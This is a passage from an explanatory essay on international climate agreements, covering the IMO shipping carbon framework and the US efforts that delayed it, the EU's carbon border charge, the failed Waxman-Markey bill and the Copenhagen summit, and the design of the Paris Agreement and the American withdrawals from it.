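Under MARPOL's tacit acceptance procedure, a government that does nothing is bound by an amendment. Treaty changes usually need governments' active approval, which is why Kyoto's second set of targets took eight years to take effect: 144 governments first had to send in their approval.

A country could not exempt its ships from the rules by objecting to them. MARPOL allows port authorities to inspect foreign ships and requires them to treat ships from non-members no more favourably than others. A member that rejects an amendment counts as a non-member for that amendment. A ship registered in an objecting country would therefore need to comply before calling at Rotterdam, Singapore or Santos, where an inspector could detain it if it had not. Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to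 net zero* adds that a ship that breaks MARPOL's rules can lose its safety certificate, without which it cannot get insurance or bank loans.

This comes close to the kind of penalty Kyoto lacked, because a government could not shield its shipowners by leaving the treaty. It would fail only on routes between countries that all refused to enforce the rules, or if governments were too afraid of retaliation to inspect ships. The United States concentrated on the second weakness, trying to make governments fear retaliation.

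### The postponement of October 2025

The IMO planned to adopt the framework at a special session in October 2025. In August four members of Trump's cabinet, including Rubio and Lutnick, promised to defeat what they called a "global carbon tax". Their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* said that the president would not accept any environmental agreement that "unduly or unfairly burdens the United States". The wording recalls the Senate's 1997 condition about economic harm, but this time the government was refusing to join and also trying to stop other countries from adopting the framework.

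On 10 October the State Department threatened countries that voted for the framework. According to Dialogue Earth, the threats included visa restrictions for their sailors, extra port fees for their ships and sanctions on their officials. A Finnish delegate said that American lobbying focused on small island states and countries with large ship registries.

At the meeting, the United States and Saudi Arabia also tried to replace tacit acceptance. According to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, their alternative would have required two thirds of the parties, with half of the world's tonnage, to notify the IMO that they accepted the amendment. Governments could then have blocked it by doing nothing. The drafting group left both options in the text.

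Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and on 17 October the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, India and Kenya, which had voted for the framework in April, supported the delay. Greece and Cyprus, two EU members with large shipping industries, abstained.

Adjourning requires only a simple majority, but adopting the framework requires two thirds. The framework received 80% of the vote in April. It would have received 46% this time if the countries that opposed the delay had voted for it, those that supported the delay had voted against it, and the rest had abstained again. If all 108 parties vote, 37 can block an amendment, slightly more than the 34 senators who can block a treaty in the United States.

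Governments also had reasons other than American pressure. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea told Dialogue Earth that they worried about import prices and did not know how the IMO would share out the fund. The University College London group estimated that transport costs in global trade could rise about 5% in 2028 and at least 20% by 2035. But governments already knew about these costs in April, when most of them supported the draft. The specific American threats came later, so they probably explain much of the change, at least among small countries that depend on American trade or visas.

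### The second failure, in December 2026

Support for a carbon price recovered somewhat during 2026. At technical talks in September, 38 countries supported keeping one at the centre of the framework and 17 opposed it, according to observers quoted by Schuler (2026) in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*. Liberia, which has one of the world's largest ship registries, wanted to replace most payments into the fund with credits that ships could trade, save or borrow. Its position mattered because countries that together hold half of the world's tonnage can stop an amendment even after a vote.

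The United States still opposed any charge and instead proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas, a fossil fuel, as an alternative fuel. A State Department cable described in E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* said that Washington "will not tolerate" a fund that spends carbon revenue on cutting the industry's emissions. In December, The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that an American official had again threatened sanctions, this time against supporters' ships and cargo.

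The committee's meeting ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote on the framework, and the session meant to adopt it did not reconvene. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to put into practice. The IMO has the voting rule that the UN climate talks lack, but its leadership preferred consensus. Consensus may be reasonable when the rules depend on inspections by national governments, but it also gives determined opponents more power than the treaty gives them.

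Members agreed instead on a three-page outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) identifies two main changes:

- **One target at first.** A single limit would replace the two targets and split into two at some later date. The outline gives neither the date nor the new limits.
- **A choice to invest.** A shipping company that missed its target could put money into clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. It might even earn a return on the investment.

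The second change could remove much of the penalty. In the earlier example, the shipowner would pay $2.82 million and not get it back. Under the outline, the owner might invest the same sum in a fuel plant and keep a stake in it. Poor island states would probably receive less, because investors would choose the most profitable projects.

The rules could now take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and the first compliance period would start on 1 January 2030. The committee will meet on 8 April 2027 and again in October, when the adjourned session could resume on the 15th. Dominguez said that even the outline is "not agreed text" and that the April talks would deal with the new text, not the old framework. However, Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, notes that the old framework is technically still under consideration.

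Under its own system, the EU charges ships for all their emissions on voyages between EU ports and half of those on voyages to or from other countries. This has given shipowners a reason to want a global rule. Before the December meeting, 107 shipping organisations asked governments to agree on one, and the International Chamber of Shipping wants it to replace regional charges. A draft resolution from October 2025 would have called the framework the only global measure of its kind, in almost the same words that ICAO had used for CORSIA. The EU's rule has therefore won part of the industry over to a global one, as supporters of early national action would predict, but the industry has no vote at the IMO.

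### How the EU charges for carbon in imports

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) needs no vote by other countries. It applies to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. Goods imported from January 2026 carry a charge, which importers pay by buying certificates from 2027 at a price that follows the price of EU allowances.

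The EU designed CBAM to prevent carbon leakage as it withdraws free allowances from European factories. The charge on imports therefore rises as the free allowances shrink. Suppose a company imports 1,000 tonnes of steel in 2026, and making each tonne emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suppose also that the EU benchmark is 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and a certificate costs €80.

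1. The steel carries 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 tonnes of emissions.
2. An EU steelmaker still receives free allowances for 97.5% of the benchmark in 2026. The importer gets the same relief: 1,000 × 1.4 × 97.5% = 1,365 tonnes.
3. The importer needs certificates for the remaining 635 tonnes, which cost €50,800.

Once the free allowances end, in 2034 or later, the importer would pay for all 2,000 tonnes, or €160,000 at the same price.

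The importer can deduct a carbon price already paid in the country of origin. If the foreign steelworks had paid €10 a tonne at home on all its emissions, the final bill would fall from €160,000 to €140,000. If that country raised its price to €80, the bill would fall to zero and its own treasury would receive the full €160,000. CBAM therefore gives a foreign government a reason to tax emissions that the EU would otherwise tax.

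### Whether other countries have responded

Several countries have introduced or extended carbon pricing since the EU proposed CBAM in 2021, though it is hard to tell how much CBAM influenced them. The evidence is best for countries that sell heavily to Europe. Turkey, which sends about two fifths of its exports to the EU, passed its first climate law in 2025 and provided for an emissions trading system. Its government had cited CBAM as a reason. The United Kingdom also had CBAM in mind when it agreed to work towards linking its carbon market with the EU's, since a link could exempt British goods from the charge.

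CBAM may have influenced when China expanded its carbon market and when India and Brazil passed carbon market laws, without being the main cause. It covers all the industries that China added in 2025, but China had planned for years to add heavy industry, and it sells most of its steel at home. India and Brazil acted partly for reasons of domestic policy.

The incentive applies only to a few products and only to the part of a country's output that goes to Europe. A steel company with one clean plant and one dirty plant can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which lowers its CBAM bill without reducing its emissions. CBAM also rewards a carbon price rather than a cap, so a country can respond fully and still let its total emissions grow. Importers have not yet had to buy certificates, so nobody can measure how the payments affect trade or emissions.

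### The dispute over fairness

Many developing countries regard CBAM as a way to make them pay for a problem that richer countries mostly caused. The 1992 convention says that developed countries should take the lead, but CBAM charges the same price for a tonne of emissions from India or Mozambique as for one from South Korea. The convention also says that climate measures, "including unilateral ones", should not be a disguised restriction on trade. Governments raised the complaint again at the UN climate conference in November 2026. *'Antalya Pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for an advocacy network that sympathises with developing countries, lists the effects of such trade measures among the issues that many of those countries thought the draft decision handled badly.

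The EU replies that CBAM treats foreign and European producers alike. In the example above, a German steelworks with the same emissions would also have to pay for 635 tonnes in 2026. The EU also argues that without a border charge, its carbon price would move production abroad without reducing world emissions. American senators made much the same argument about leakage in 1997, when they demanded that developing countries accept limits.

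Both sides have a point because they apply different standards. Trade law usually requires equal treatment of producers, and CBAM's design follows that standard fairly closely, although Russia has challenged the measure at the World Trade Organization. The climate convention, however, promised developing countries different treatment. A small exporter may also find it harder than a German company to measure and verify its emissions, and without verified figures it can face a charge based on high default values.

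The EU could meet part of the objection by giving the revenue back. The CBAM law mentions financial support for the least developed countries but does not reserve any of the revenue for them, and the Commission wants most of it for the EU budget. The United States has had more success with its complaints. After it raised concerns about smaller American companies, the Commission promised in a joint trade statement in August 2025 to work on "additional flexibilities" in how it applies CBAM.

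## The failed US climate bill and the Copenhagen summit, 2009–2010

In 2009, the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have created a carbon market more than twice the size of Europe's and charged for carbon in imports, as the EU did many years later. Supporters hoped that President Barack Obama would sign the bill before governments met in Copenhagen that December to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, but the Senate never voted on it. American negotiators took an offer to the summit that depended on the unpassed bill, and the summit led to a list of pledges that each government wrote for itself.

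### Legislating first

The Clinton administration had accepted its Kyoto target without a domestic law to meet it. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) concluded from this that an American government usually fails when it tries to make domestic policy through international talks. Obama's supporters in Congress instead tried to pass a climate law first and then negotiate an agreement that matched it.

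A climate law would have shown other governments that the United States could keep its commitments. An opinion article on the website of The World (2017), written weeks before the summit, argued that a law would have given American negotiators a chance of persuading developing countries to limit their own emissions.

A treaty also needed 67 Senate votes if every senator voted, while a bill needed 60 to end debate. Even if the bill had passed, a binding treaty could still have been up to seven votes short. Todd Stern, Obama's chief climate negotiator, seems to have planned for this. According to RealClearWire's *Stern's Climate Lesson for the Trump Administration* (2024), an opinion piece about Stern's own account, he wanted a text that would never go to the Senate.

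According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments at a 2007 conference in Bali set 2009 as the deadline for a new agreement, after the United States first objected that developing countries must make commitments too. Obama took office in January 2009, less than a year before the deadline and in the middle of a severe recession, and Congress spent much of that year on health insurance.

### The Waxman-Markey bill

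Two House Democrats, Henry Waxman of California and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, introduced the American Clean Energy and Security Act in May 2009. Like the EU system, it combined a falling cap with tradable allowances. The cap would have cut emissions from covered sources to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (2009).

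The sponsors won votes mainly by offering free allowances, which would have made up about four fifths of the total in the early years. Local electricity companies would have received the largest share, on condition that they used its value to help their customers. Steel, cement and other industries exposed to foreign competition would have received up to 15%. The cap for 2020 was about 5 billion tonnes, so at $20 an allowance, Congress was deciding who would receive allowances worth $100 billion a year. Giving them away shifted the cap's cost away from the industries and regions most likely to oppose it, without loosening the cap.

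Offsets, credits for cuts made outside the capped sectors or abroad, softened the bill further. The cap required a cut of about 1 billion tonnes a year by 2020, and companies could use up to 2 billion tonnes of offsets, so in principle they could have met the whole requirement without reducing their own emissions.

From 2020, the import charge would have required importers to buy special allowances for certain goods from countries without comparable climate rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* (2009) notes that the bill would also have limited the power of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases under existing law. That gave some companies a reason to prefer the bill to EPA regulation.

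The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, so it would have failed if four supporters had changed sides. Eight Republicans supported it and 44 Democrats opposed it, many of them from districts that depended on coal, oil, farming or heavy industry.

### What the negotiators could offer

On 25 November, the White House announced that Obama was prepared to offer an emissions cut "in the range of" 17% from 2005 levels by 2020, a figure taken from the bill. The offer depended on strong contributions from China and other emerging economies, and the final figure would follow whatever law Congress passed.

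The offer looked much smaller when measured from 1990, as Kyoto's targets were. American emissions rose about 16% between 1990 and 2005, so a 17% cut from the 2005 level would leave them about 4% below 1990. Scientific American's *U.S. Commits to Greenhouse Gas Cuts under Copenhagen Climate Accord* gives the same figure. The Clinton administration had accepted a 7% cut at Kyoto, with a deadline about ten years earlier, and the EU was already promising 20% by 2020.

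India called the American goal "measly", and Britain complained of an "ambition gap" between the US and Europe, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. Stern asked other governments to be "sensitive to what is do-able in the United States". The Christian Science Monitor's *At climate talks, US to offer 17 percent emissions cut by 2020* suggested that a 17% cut might be the most the Senate would approve. Even 17% was optimistic, because the Senate had only begun work on its own version of the climate bill.

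Before the summit, Obama and other leaders announced that it would not produce a treaty. The National Security Archive reported at the time that many blamed uncertainty about the Senate.

### The summit

About 115 national leaders came to Copenhagen. Governments had been negotiating on two tracks since Bali, one on new Kyoto targets for rich countries after 2012 and the other on a wider agreement that would include the United States. The EU wanted a single binding treaty for everyone, at the summit or by a fixed date in 2010. Most developing countries wanted to keep Kyoto, under which only rich countries had targets. By June 2009 the draft of the wider agreement was nearly 200 pages long, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009).

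The hardest dispute was over what China and India should commit to. John Kerry, who was leading the Senate's work on the bill, told the summit that the only workable solution was one in which "all major emitters take on binding commitments", as The Nation's *Kerry Comes To Copenhagen* reports. He pointed out that developing countries would produce 97% of the growth in emissions over the next two decades. China and India replied that rich countries should take the lead, as the 1992 convention says. They were willing to announce domestic goals but would not make them binding in international law.

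The United States also wanted outsiders to check whether China was carrying out its goals. China regarded this as interference, at least for measures it paid for itself. Under the compromise, developing countries would check their own actions and report every two years. Other governments could discuss the reports through "international consultations and analysis", under guidelines that respected national sovereignty. Actions that rich countries paid for would be subject to full international checks.

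Obama settled the final wording of the Copenhagen Accord on 18 December with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The text was barely three pages long, and Stern later called it "more a sketch than a painting", according to the Insurance Journal (2010). The accord recognised the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and promised poorer countries $30 billion over three years, with a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020. It set no emission target for any country and left out a deadline for a binding treaty that late drafts had included.

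The full conference then argued about the accord for most of a 13-hour session. Most negotiating groups supported it, but some developing countries objected that a few leaders had written it in private, without using the texts that everyone else had spent two years negotiating. Because decisions required consensus, the conference could only "take note" of the accord. The Third World Network's *Draft TWN Analysis on the Copenhagen Accord* (2010) pointed out that nobody knew how the accord would now operate, because the leaders had called it "operational immediately" on the assumption that everyone would adopt it.

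### The pledges under the accord

The accord asked countries to submit their own targets or actions for 2020 by 31 January 2010. Legal Planet's *US Reportedly Submits Copenhagen Accord Pledge Today* (2010) notes that the accord had no procedure for signature or ratification, and a government could join by writing a letter.

| Country | Pledge for 2020 | Condition or status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 17% below 2005 | Subject to the law Congress was expected to pass |
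| Canada | 17% below 2005 | To match the final American target |
| European Union | 20% below 1990 | 30% if others made comparable efforts |
| China | 40–45% less carbon dioxide per unit of GDP than in 2005 | Voluntary |
| India | 20–25% lower emissions per unit of GDP than in 2005, without farming | Voluntary |

Stern (2010) sent the American pledge to the UN on 28 January. He wrote that the United States assumed other rich countries and the more advanced developing countries would submit pledges too. Canada's target depended on the American one, which depended on the Senate.

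China's pledge allowed its emissions to grow quickly. If its economy grew by 8% a year from 2005 to 2020, GDP would reach 3.17 times its 2005 level. Even with 45% less carbon dioxide per unit of GDP, emissions would rise by 74% (3.17 × 0.55 = 1.74). But China had submitted a numerical goal to an international list, which it had refused to do under Kyoto.

Fifty-five countries met the deadline for submitting pledges under the Copenhagen Accord. They produced 78% of the world's emissions according to McMahon's *Copenhagen signatories submit pledges, reveal fear of commitment*, and two thirds according to JURIST's *More than 50 countries submit climate change plans under Copenhagen treaty* (2010). The higher figure came from the UN and counted emissions from energy use. By either measure, the pledges covered far more of the world's emissions than Kyoto's targets did, but they were not binding,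 and the accord had no penalties. The Marshall Islands, which lie about two metres above the sea, pledged a 40% cut and asked for a binding treaty at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. formalizes pledge on cutting greenhouse gases*.

Governments had tried to negotiate targets for one another since 1995. Copenhagen replaced this with pledge and review, in which each country chooses its own commitment and others examine it. A year later, the conference in Cancún brought the pledges into the formal UN process. The United States had strong reasons to keep this model. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2017), Copenhagen removed "the first bricks" from the wall between rich and developing countries, and American politics required targets that countries set for themselves.

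### The end of the bill in the Senate

The bill's prospects worsened after the summit. In January 2010 the Democrats lost a special election in Massachusetts, and with it their sixtieth Senate seat. Kerry had been working with Joe Lieberman, an independent, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, on a compromise that offered support for nuclear power and offshore drilling in return for a cap on emissions. In April an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig began a huge oil spill, which made drilling much harder to offer. Graham left the talks days later.

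Kerry and Lieberman published their American Power Act in May anyway. The Pew Center's *Detailed Summary of the American Power Act* (2010) shows that the first part of the bill was about nuclear power, a sign of how far they had gone to attract new supporters. On 22 July, Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, gave up on a cap because he did not have 60 votes. In October Joe Manchin, the Democrat who went on to win the late Robert Byrd's seat in West Virginia, fired a rifle at a copy of the "cap and trade bill" in a television campaign advertisement.

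### Federal climate policy since 2010

The United States came close to its 17% target without the bill. Emissions in 2019 were about 13% below their 2005 level, mostly because cheap gas and renewable energy had replaced coal. They were about 21% below it in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. The cap might therefore have cost less than its opponents feared, though few people in 2009 expected gas to become so cheap.

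Obama's government relied on the Clean Air Act instead of a new law. On 7 December 2009, the first day of the Copenhagen summit, the EPA had issued its endangerment finding that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding required the agency to regulate emissions from new vehicles. By 2015 the government was citing fuel-economy and building standards as how it would reach the 17% target, according to Forest Trends' *US Climate Action Plan Steers Clear of Global Market Mechanisms*.

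The EPA's Clean Power Plan of August 2015 would have cut emissions from power stations, partly by shifting production from coal to gas and renewables. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016, before it took effect. In June 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the court ruled that Congress had not clearly given the agency the power to force such a shift. The EPA could still set standards for individual plants, and in 2024 it required coal plants and some gas plants to capture part of their carbon dioxide.

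In August 2022 Congress passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and factories rather than capping emissions. It passed the Senate 51 to 50 under a budget procedure that does not require 60 votes. In July 2025 a Republican Congress ended the credits for electric cars and set early deadlines for wind and solar projects.

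In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and in September it repealed the standards for power stations. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* describes this as ending greenhouse gas regulation of the country's two largest sources.

Opponents of the repeal filed the first suit against it on 18 February, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). In August, Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) reported that the court had still not scheduled the main arguments. Both writers favour the repeal and accuse the court of stalling. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* says it is unclear whether judges will accept a complete retreat.

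The administration told the Supreme Court that states and cities cannot sue oil companies over climate damage because regulating emissions is the EPA's job. Lawyers quoted in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) think this argument is weaker now that the EPA denies having that power.

### Negotiating with two audiences

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a "two-level game" in which negotiators bargain both with other governments and with the legislators and interest groups at home who must approve the result. He called the agreements that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". Governments can reach a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap.

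Copenhagen fits this theory well. The Senate might have accepted a cut of about 17%, but a treaty that made the cut binding would have needed similar commitments from China. China and India would not accept binding targets or intrusive checks. The only terms all sides would accept were non-binding pledges with light review, and the leaders agreed to almost exactly that.

The House had voted on the 17% figure five months before Obama offered it, which gives evidence of what legislators would accept that is independent of what negotiators signed. Without such evidence, it is easy to apply the theory in hindsight by inferring the legislature's limits from the agreement itself. The theory also predicts that a negotiator can use a difficult legislature's resistance to win concessions. The Senate's resistance helped Stern persuade other governments to tolerate a weak target, but it also made it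 harder for him to demand more of them.

Putnam's theory doesn't explain why the Senate's win-set was so small. The obvious answer is that senators worried about free riding and did not want Americans to pay for a benefit that China would share. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger gave a different answer in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020).

### Winners and losers at home

Aklin and Mildenberger argue that climate policy depends mainly on domestic conflict between those who would gain from it and those who would lose. They reason that if free riding were the main obstacle, governments would act when others acted and do little without a treaty to restrain free riders. They find that governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what others did or whether such a treaty existed.

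In *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* (2023), Kennard and Schnakenberg reply that standard models of free riding imply neither of these things. In the ten-country example, free riders would not respond to others' cuts, and a country with large enough local benefits would act without a treaty. If so, Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence does not distinguish between the two explanations. In *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), Aklin and Mildenberger maintain that evidence for free riding is still missing.

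Other researchers have looked for a better test. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) relies on the fact that a larger country keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts. In the ten-country example, a country with three times the population would get back about $30 from a cut instead of $10. If free riding were the main problem, larger countries should have higher carbon prices, other things being equal. The 2020 data did not show this. But carbon prices leave out subsidies and most regulation, which have been the main federal climate policies in the United States.

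*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas* compares countries' later pledges under the Paris Agreement. For every tonne the United States pledged to cut, the rest of the world pledged to cut between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes. Other countries therefore did not leave all the cuts to the United States, though these figures do not establish that American pledges caused theirs. The rest of the world also emits roughly seven times as much as the United States, so a ratio of 2.5 would be less than a proportional share. Justin Melnick finds that countries' climate efforts tend to rise together. In his model, governments can still free ride, but they also have more reason to try green policies when they see them succeed abroad.

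The history of Waxman-Markey gives Aklin and Mildenberger considerable support. The House passed the bill without a treaty or any Chinese commitment. Its sponsors used most of their bargaining power to compensate likely losers at home, and ICIJ counted 2,810 climate lobbyists in Washington, about five for each member of Congress. The bill still failed in 2010 despite China's pledge. The 2022 law, which gave money to potential winners and imposed no carbon price, passed without any condition on other countries.

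Senators also had real fears about China. In August 2009 ten Democratic senators, mostly from industrial states, told Obama that they could not support a bill without protection against imports from countries with weaker rules. They were defending people at home who might lose from the bill, and the size of those losses depended on what China did. China's pledge was a poor test of whether reciprocity would have helped, because it was voluntary and let emissions rise. Domestic conflict probably explains more of the bill's failure, but a binding Chinese limit would have weakened one of the opponents' best arguments.

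Passing the bill probably would not have produced a binding treaty. China and India had their own reasons for refusing binding targets, and a treaty would still have needed 67 votes in the Senate. But a law would have let Stern make an offer that no longer depended on the Senate, and other governments might have taken it more seriously.

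## The Paris Agreement and its self-set national pledges

In 2015 governments wrote Copenhagen's system of self-chosen pledges into a binding treaty. The Paris Agreement obliges every member to submit a new climate pledge every five years and report on its progress, but each country decides how much to promise. Almost every state joined, including China and India. The United States has joined twice and left twice, and faced no penalty under the treaty either time. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that countries have less freedom in choosing their pledges than some of them had argued. Its opinion has influenced national courts but does not bind governments.

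### From Durban to Paris

The talks that led to the Paris Agreement began with a mandate that governments adopted in Durban, South Africa, in December 2011. The Berlin Mandate of 1995 had ruled out new commitments for developing countries. The Durban mandate called for an agreement "applicable to all Parties", to be ready by 2015 and to apply from 2020, but did not specify what it would oblige them to do. The EU wanted the result to be a treaty, but India did not want to promise that in advance. On the last night they accepted a Brazilian compromise that allowed a protocol, another legal instrument or "an agreed outcome with legal force".

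In Warsaw in 2013, governments invited each country to prepare its own pledge, officially called a "nationally determined contribution" (NDC). China and India had insisted on the word "contribution" instead of "commitment". One of the two co-chairs of the talks writes, in an account published by the research institute IIED (2021), that NDCs would not have come about unless the co-chairs had put forward their own text. This may overstate their role, because the United States and China had both favoured self-chosen targets since Copenhagen.

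In November 2014 Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, announced their pledges together. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would stop growing around 2030. By the end of the Paris conference, more than 180 countries had submitted pledges. Most governments had already chosen their targets, so the negotiators in Paris were arguing about the rules for the pledges.

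### What the treaty makes binding

The text, UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, combines duties about procedure with much looser language about how far each country should cut its emissions.

| Provision | What it says | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature goal (Article 2) | Hold warming "well below 2 °C" and try to limit it to 1.5°C | Shared aim, with no share assigned to any country |
| Submitting pledges (4.2, 4.9) | Each country "shall" prepare a pledge and submit a new one every five years | Binding procedure |
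| Size and form of the pledge | Each country decides | Non-binding content |
| Domestic measures (4.2) | Countries "shall" pursue measures aimed at achieving their pledges | Binding duty to try, but not to succeed |
| Ambition (4.3) | Each new pledge "will" go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition" | Disputed |
| Rich countries' targets (4.4) | They "should" adopt absolute limits for their whole economies | Non-binding content |
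| Reporting (13) | Each country "shall" report its emissions and its progress | Binding procedure |
| Global stocktake (14) | Every five years from 2023, the members "shall" assess their collective progress | Binding procedure |
| Compliance committee (15) | Experts promote compliance in a "non-punitive" way | No power to penalise |

In *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, the Oxford lawyer Lavanya Rajamani examines each stage of the review process and finds that the rules prevent reviewers from judging whether a pledge is strong enough. A country submitting a pledge explains why it considers the pledge fair and ambitious. It must supply other details only "as applicable" to the kind of pledge it has chosen, so its choice of pledge also determines how much it must disclose.

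Countries then report every two years, and technical experts check the reports for clarity and consistency. The rules forbid the experts to review the "adequacy or appropriateness" of a pledge. Other governments can then discuss the country's progress, but not whether it should have promised more. This is still an advance on Copenhagen, under which developing countries would have done their own checks on the actions they funded themselves. Under Paris, outside experts review China's reports as well as Germany's, with some flexibility for developing countries that need it.

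The global stocktake compares the members' combined efforts with the temperature goal, but it is not allowed to single out any country. Governments are supposed to use the result when they prepare their next pledges, again in a "nationally determined manner".

The compliance committee can open a case on its own initiative if a country fails to meet certain procedural duties, such as submitting a pledge, but it cannot consider what a pledge contains. By April 2025 it had opened cases on 171 members over missing pledges. The committee therefore seems to do its job, but governments do not seem to have feared its attention much.

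Pledges would be easier to compare if governments agreed on features that every pledge must have. Governments have discussed this idea for more than a decade. In 2018 they postponed further discussion to 2024, and in 2024 they postponed it again to 2026. Some countries object that any guidance on features would limit their right to determine their own pledges.

### "Shall", "should" and the Senate

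US negotiators needed a treaty that President Obama could join on his own authority, because they could not get a two-thirds vote in a Republican Senate. Most of the Paris text allowed this. Its reporting duties built on those in the UNFCCC, which the Senate had approved. Article 9 obliges rich countries to provide climate finance only "in continuation of their existing obligations". The government could also pursue its pledge under existing laws, chiefly the Clean Air Act.

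A legal duty to adopt an emission target would have been much harder to defend as a continuation of existing law. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee considered the UNFCCC in 1992, it stated on the record that any later agreement on targets and timetables would have to come back to the Senate.

On 12 December 2015, the last day of the conference, the French hosts handed out a final draft in which Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall" undertake economy-wide emission targets, while developing countries "should" continue to strengthen their efforts. American lawyers noticed, and John Kerry, by then secretary of state, told the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, that the United States could not accept the text. The French treated the word "shall" as a drafting error. After a delay for consultations, a UN official read out the change from "shall" to "should" in a list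 of minor corrections. Fabius then declared the agreement adopted before Nicaragua, which had objections, could speak.

The original wording would have required rich countries to have a target, but it was unclear whether they would have had to achieve it. Even a requirement to have a target would have been a new duty for rich countries alone, and the US Senate had opposed such duties by 95 votes to 0 in 1997. If any other government had insisted on "shall", the United States would probably have had to stay out of the agreement.

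Obama joined the Paris Agreement by executive agreement on 3 September 2016. Republican senators complained that joining required their consent, but they had no practical way to stop him. Donald Trump likewise did not ask Congress before leaving.

### Participation and ambition

The Paris Agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption, while Kyoto took more than seven years. The agreement's conditions for taking effect resembled Kyoto's, except that its 55% threshold applied to global emissions. The United States and China, which together produced about 38% of those emissions, joined on the same day, and India and the EU followed in October.

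The main argument for self-set pledges is that a treaty with binding targets would probably have covered as little of the world's emissions as Kyoto's second period did. China and India had refused binding targets at Kyoto and Copenhagen, and nothing suggests that they would have accepted them in 2015. In written statements to the International Court of Justice in 2024, China and the United States both defended national determination, which China called the "principal approach" to climate change.

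The design also helped replace the old division between rich and developing countries. The agreement has no list like Annex I, and it adds the words "in the light of different national circumstances" to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. The ICJ later said that a country's status as developed or developing "is not static". A country can therefore face higher expectations as its emissions grow, without an amendment to an annex.

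The argument against the design is that it does little to prevent free riding. In the ten-country example, each country would still gain most by promising only the cuts that are worthwhile at home. It could submit that pledge on time, report on it honestly and follow every procedural rule. The expectation that each pledge will go further than the last does not solve this problem, because a country could meet it by promising a 5% cut, then 7%, then 9%.

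Countries also judge the fairness of their own pledges. In earlier work that Rajamani cites, she and her colleagues found that governments used objective indicators in selective and self-serving ways. A country with high total emissions and a large population, for example, has reason to emphasise emissions per person. The first global stocktake concluded in 2023 that the members were "not yet collectively on track" to meet the treaty's goals.

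Supporters of the design expected regular reporting and public criticism to push governments to promise more over time. At home, voters, courts and opposition parties can add to that pressure by holding a government to the number it pledged. But such pressure works best on governments that already care about their climate record.

### American entries and exits

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2016 | Obama joins the Paris Agreement |
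| 1 June 2017 | Trump announces that the United States will leave |
| 4 November 2019 | The United States gives notice, on the first day the treaty allows |
| 4 November 2020 | It leaves, a day after the presidential election |
| 20 January 2021 | Joe Biden applies to rejoin on his first day in office |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States is a member again |
| 27 January 2025 | The second Trump administration gives notice |
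| 27 January 2026 | The United States leaves for the second time |
| 27 February 2027 | Its exit from the UNFCCC is due to take effect |

Because of the three-year wait and the year's notice, the first US exit took almost all of Trump's first term. The second took only a year, because by 2025 more than three years had passed since Biden rejoined. The rule keeps a country in the agreement for at least four years each time it joins, about the length of a presidential term. It stops a new president from giving notice immediately only if the country joined less than three years earlier.

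The Paris Agreement imposes no penalty on a country that leaves. The United States, which has left, can still attend meetings as an observer but has no say in decisions. The only other countries outside the agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen. Leaving does not affect the EU's carbon charge on imports, which does not depend on the exporting country's treaty memberships. Some recent EU trade deals, including those with Britain and New Zealand, allow the EU to respond if its partner seriously undermines the agreement, but the EU has no such deal with the United States.

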